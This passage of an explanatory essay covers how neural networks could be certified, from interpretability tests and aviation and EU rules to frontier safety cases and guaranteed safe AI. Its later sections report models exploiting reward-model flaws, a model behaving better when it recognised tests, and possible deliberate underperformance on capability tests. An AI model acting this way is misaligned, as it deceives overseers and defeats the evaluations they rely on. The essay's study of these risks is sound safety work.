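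Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and which explanations the evidence cannot tell apart. Sometimes a theorem can show which explanations those are. For example, under certain assumptions, a type of autoencoder trained on pairs of texts can recover the concepts that differ between them, but if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the autoencoder cannot separate them. The neuron that might detect either doctors or men is ambiguous for the same reason.

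These standards would prevent many exaggerated claims. They also make it easier to see which bridging assumption a claim needs, but they do not provide evidence about inputs outside the tested conditions.

### Testing explanations against random networks

The dead-salmon problem has a more direct remedy. Méloux and colleagues propose to run the same interpretability method on copies of the network with random weights, and to accept a finding only if the trained network clearly beats them. If *b* of *B* random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

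*p* = (1 + *b*) / (*B* + 1)

One way to test a probe is to compare its results on a trained network with its results on random copies of that network. In a test on BERT with 20 random copies, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained network, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer. For probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed the test. The test can therefore reject some findings without rejecting all of them.

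With 20 copies, *p* cannot fall below 1/21, or 4.8%. A layer passes at the usual 5% level only if it beats every copy, so a failure is weak evidence that training made no difference. If the threshold is strictly corrected for testing all twelve of BERT's layers, no layer can pass with fewer than about 240 copies. Running that many is feasible for probes but slow for methods that take hours on each copy.

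Méloux and colleagues themselves call this a very low bar. A finding that meets it reflects something the network learned, but may be only one of several explanations, or may not hold for a new kind of input.

### Training networks to be easier to read

Engineers can also change the network instead of the method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections. They pruned the models to find the circuits for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and many of their parts corresponded to recognisable concepts.

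Making the weights sparser made models easier to read, but it also made models of a given size less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, though the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The largest language models have many thousands of times more.

Sparse weights could help with completeness as well as readability. To show that nothing else alters a circuit's output, an auditor has to consider every connection leading into it, and a sparse network has far fewer of them. But Gao and colleagues identified their circuits by performance on sample inputs, so someone would still have to prove that the remaining connections never change the answer on other inputs in the domain.

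## What a certificate would have to contain, and what is asked for today

Even a complete account of a network's computation would be only one part of a certificate. Anyone who relies on the network also needs to know which inputs the certificate covers, what counts as a right answer, and how to notice when the inputs have changed. Regulators and developers already ask for several of these things, but mostly as test results and records of how a team built the system.

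### Six requirements

A certificate needs a stated domain because a network can be accurate on one set of inputs and useless on another. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tells applicants to define an "operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which the learned component will operate. Applicants then use this definition to choose data and to monitor inputs in service. To check that a data set covers the domain, they can split each condition, such as altitude or time of day, into ranges and count the examples in each combination of ranges.

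With ten conditions and five ranges for each, there are nearly ten million combinations, so most will have few examples or none. EASA also wants applicants to evaluate performance over all pairs of conditions, which here means 1,125 combinations. Testing these is manageable, but it can miss a fault that appears only when fog, a low sun and a wet runway occur together.

If a task has no specification, nobody can say whether an output is wrong, so a certificate needs a substitute that its users accept, such as the verdict of a panel of doctors or a diagnosis that later tests confirm. If the substitute is the panel's verdict, the certificate should cover only agreement with the panel, not detection of the disease.

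Structural evidence has to cover the whole computation, because an unexplained part can overturn the answer that the explained part supports. It also has to apply to the version that people will use. Engineers often round a trained network's weights or convert it to another format so that it runs on smaller hardware. Rounding that shifts a score by 0.01 can reverse any answer that led by less than that. EASA therefore asks applicants to show that such changes have preserved the properties they verified, and expects this to need special techniques such as formal methods. A certificate that claims only a low average error on one data source doesn't need structural evidence, because a held-out test is enough.

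A certificate would have to state the bridging assumption and justify it. In supervised learning, the usual assumption is that training data and future data come from the same unchanging process in the real world (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*). An applicant could easily state this, but justifying it would take specific reasons, for example that a hospital will keep its X-ray machines and its rules for deciding which patients to scan.

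A permitted error rate lets users decide whether a system is good enough for their purpose. One overall rate is rarely enough, because a missed pneumonia and a false alarm have very different consequences. The certificate should also give the chance that the limits it states are wrong.

Finally, a stated domain protects people only if someone notices when the system has left it. EASA describes a function that returns the probability that a set of data comes from the intended domain. Testers can check that this probability is low for data from outside the domain, but only for the kinds of outside data they thought to collect. The function also misses changes that leave each input looking normal, such as a rise in heart failure among a hospital's patients, which makes cloudy lungs a poorer sign of pneumonia. To notice this, the hospital has to keep comparing some of the network's answers with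 confirmed diagnoses.

### Filling in the form for three systems

The table applies these requirements to three invented examples.

| Requirement | Network that adds | Classifier for pneumonia | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | All pairs of numbers with up to ten digits | Adults X-rayed on listed machines at five named hospitals | Blank |
| Specification or substitute | Arithmetic | Substitute: diagnoses that later tests confirm | Blank, except for tasks with checkable answers |
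| Structural evidence for the whole computation | Proof from the design and 200 checks | Blank | Blank |
| Bridging assumption | The hardware runs the network as designed | Future patients at these hospitals resemble those in the test | Blank |
| Permitted error | None | At most 4.7% of pneumonia cases missed, with 95% confidence, and a separate limit on false alarms | Blank, except for narrow tasks |
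| Detecting departure from the domain | Reject anything other than two numbers of up to ten digits | Check the machine and the patient's age, and compare a sample of answers with confirmed diagnoses | Blank |

The adding network has about 10²⁰ possible inputs, far too many to try one by one, but a suitable design makes that unnecessary:

1. The network works through the columns from right to left and uses the same weights for each.
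2. In each column it receives two digits and a carry, and returns one digit and a new carry. The design rounds the carry to 0 or 1 and passes nothing else to the next column.
3. A column therefore has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs, and an engineer runs the network on all of them.
4. If all 200 results are right, the first column passes the correct carry to the second, the second passes the correct carry to the third, and so on to the end.

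The 200 checks prove the exact claim for every pair of numbers in the domain because only the carry passes between columns. An auditor can confirm this from the architecture without interpreting any weights. In an ordinary transformer, every digit can influence every part of the answer, so the same 200 checks would prove much less, and the certificate's structural entry would stay blank until somebody found another proof.

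The entries for the classifier are based on testing. Suppose it missed 40 of 2,000 pneumonia patients in a random sample from the five hospitals. Its measured miss rate is then 2%, and Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 2.7 points. This is a usable certificate, although nobody has explained how the network works. But it doesn't cover a sixth hospital. That would require either a new test or enough structural evidence to show which local facts the network depends on.

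Most of the blanks in the language model's form result from leaving its domain unspecified. If people may enter any text, no general rule defines the right answer and no input counts as outside the domain. The developer can fill in more of the form by making a narrower claim, for example about translating a particular type of document.

The developer can also stop relying on the model for correctness. Suppose the model writes mathematical proofs in a formal language and an ordinary program checks every step. Users then need a certificate for the checker, and a bad proof from the model only wastes their time. EASA (2026) says something similar in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities: an AI tool used in aviation may not need qualification (formal approval for use) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

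### Aviation

Ordinary aircraft software already comes with a form of structural evidence. Engineers trace its source code to the functional requirements, so they can find any line that serves no requirement. In the adding program that ignores hundreds, the line that sets the hundreds digit to zero would fail this check. But according to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft industry standard, people cannot trace the low-level details of a learned model to what the aircraft needs.

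EASA's replacement is "learning assurance", a set of planned steps meant to give confidence that a team has found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the result generalises well enough. Applicants describe the architecture, show that the data are complete and representative, and keep the test data separate from the training and validation data. They test the trained model on ordinary cases, edge cases and inputs from outside the domain. They also vary the training data or the random starting weights to see how much the outcome changes, which could expose some underspecification that a single test score would not show.

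One objective asks applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA gives a bound based on the VC dimension *d* as an example. For *n* training examples and a risk δ that the bound fails, it is

generalisation gap < √((*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

Even for a network with a VC dimension of only 10,000, bounding the gap to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA notes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data, and for the time being it points applicants to bounds from a large test set. The objective is still worded in terms of learning theory, but in practice applicants can meet it with a held-out test.

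The scheme therefore relies mainly on process and testing, with a small part for evidence from internals. EASA wants to open the black box "as much as practicable", and its explainability objectives are meant partly to help engineers find errors and unintended behaviour. It considers formal methods promising for showing robustness, but notes that they currently seem to work only around particular inputs. Even the check on data relies heavily on judgement. A research project for EASA found that experts have to assess the data's completeness case by case, using several methods.

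The agency limits what this evidence can justify. It will initially exclude systems that go on learning in service, and will exclude learned components from the two highest assurance levels, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The draft industry standard similarly covers only supervised learning that has finished before use, and goes no higher than level C, the third-highest. In their presentation, SAE International & EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, which describes a certificate based on testing. Excluding the most critical functions is consistent with this, because testing cannot establish the very low failure rates they need.

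Neither set of rules is final. In August 2025 the committee writing the industry standard hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency still had to respond to public comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a draft of its next guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present.

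### European law and commercial certification

The European Union's AI Act applies to a much wider range of systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and keep it throughout their lifetime. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Providers can meet the robustness requirement partly with backup systems or plans for failing safely.

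The Act does not set a maximum error rate or require an explanation of the weights, so a provider can satisfy Article 15 with test results, documentation and engineering precautions. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Aviation follows a separate route, in which EASA turns the Act's requirements into specifications for aircraft and air traffic systems.

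A company can also ask an independent body to certify its product. Winter and colleagues designed such a scheme for TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company. Auditors work through a catalogue that covers secure software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. Much of the scheme's value lies in catching ordinary mistakes, such as reporting performance on the training set as if it came from a test set, or letting information about the test cases leak into training. These mistakes can make a bad model look good, and they're hard to detect from the model alone.

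The scheme covers only supervised learning in low-risk applications, and its catalogue relies on process and testing.

Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Yes we care!*, propose "care labels" modelled on those in clothes. A label lists a learning method's theoretical guarantees and shows whether a particular implementation on particular hardware meets them. For instance, in models that represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another, the junction tree algorithm computes exact probabilities, while loopy belief propagation is faster but often gives values that are too high or too low. A label could carry a warning about this and list how much time and energy each method needs.

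This kind of certificate uses mathematical proof as well as measurement, but the proof covers the algorithm, not the learned model. If a medical model has learned a false connection between age and a disease, the junction tree algorithm will correctly compute the probability that the model implies, but that probability will be wrong.

### Safety cases for frontier models

The developers of the most capable general models cannot provide what a certificate of correctness on every input would require, so they and their critics increasingly discuss whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A system can meet this standard and still get many answers wrong. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system meets it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way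 for developers to explain why they think a system does not pose an unacceptable risk.

The evidence a developer needs depends on how it argues that a model is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it would behave well even if it could do harm, and credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Tests of dangerous abilities can support the first, and attempts to defeat the safeguards can support the second. The third depends most on the model's internals, because a model that behaves well in tests might behave differently when it has a real opportunity to cause harm.

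Writing the argument out makes its bridging assumptions easier to find. Suppose a developer argues that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon because it failed every test of the relevant skills. This assumes that the testers drew out the model's full ability, that the model did not deliberately underperform, and that users will not gain tools that make up for its weaknesses. A reviewer can question each assumption separately, but stating the assumptions does not show that they are true.

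According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, Anthropic's policy at the time committed the company to developing an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its safety and security practices match new legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework applies mainly to models that the company has released, but it also covers some internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. A framework like this is mostly evidence that a company has a procedure for assessing risk. A safety case would also have to show what that procedure found for a particular model.

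### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for much stronger assurance than a typical safety case offers. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

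Suppose a learned network chooses doses for an insulin pump. The world model assumes that one unit of insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar by at most 3 millimoles per litre, and the specification forbids a level below 4. If the level is now 10, any dose of up to two units is safe, because 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. A simple program can check each dose before the pump delivers it and block any that fails. The guarantee then covers the network even if nobody understands how it works.

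Now suppose exercise makes the patient more sensitive to insulin, so that each unit lowers the level by 4. Two units then bring it down to 2, which is dangerous, even though the calculation was valid. No proof about the network can show that the bridging assumption in the world model is true.

Dickson (2024) presses this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs apply to mathematical models, not the physical world, and that models of complicated systems such as the human body are too rough to support strong guarantees. Collecting enough accurate data about the starting conditions would also be hard. The programme can still work in narrow settings, where engineers can measure how wrong a model might be and leave a margin. The pump's designers, for example, could assume 5 millimoles per unit and accept smaller doses. The objection is much more serious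 for a general AI system that talks to millions of people. A world model for that system would have to predict how people respond to what it writes, and the specification would have to define harm mathematically.

The proposal's main advantage is that it makes the world model and the specification explicit, so other people can criticise them. Most current schemes leave at least one of them partly implicit.

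### Interpretability in release decisions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to understand their models before the models become much more powerful. He hopes for something like a brain scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive. He wrote that Anthropic aimed, by 2027, to have interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in a model.

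An experiment at Anthropic gives this hope some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, all with access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. Access clearly helped, but the experiment does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also searched the training data and studied the model's behaviour.

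Anthropic has since used interpretability in assessments before release. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model often recognised when it was being tested and then behaved unusually well. When researchers suppressed internal representations connected with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. Anthropic still judged the model a real improvement on earlier ones and released it. The company used similar tools on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, partly to investigate odd behaviour it had already observed.

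In these assessments, interpretability made behavioural evidence more informative but did not replace it. Suppressing the representations gave the researchers a better test, but not a description of everything the model might do. If the model had other ways of recognising a test, the corrected results could still be too favourable.

This fits the view of Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, that interpretability is worthwhile as one of several imperfect safeguards that may fail in different ways. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to give highly reliable assurance about very capable systems. Interpretability tools make errors and leave much of a network unexplained, so finding no sign of deception does not show that there is none.

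Amodei and Nanda disagree about how far the methods will get, but even a scan that detects most problems would fall short of a certificate. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and that a scan finds 90 of these with no false alarms. Ten faulty models then pass along with 900 sound ones, so a model that passes still has about a 1.1% chance of being faulty. That is a large improvement on 10%, and a good reason to run the scan before releasing a model. But researchers would have to measure the 90% detection rate on faults they know about, most of which they planted themselves. Applying that rate to faults that arise by accident in training assumes that these are equally easy to find.
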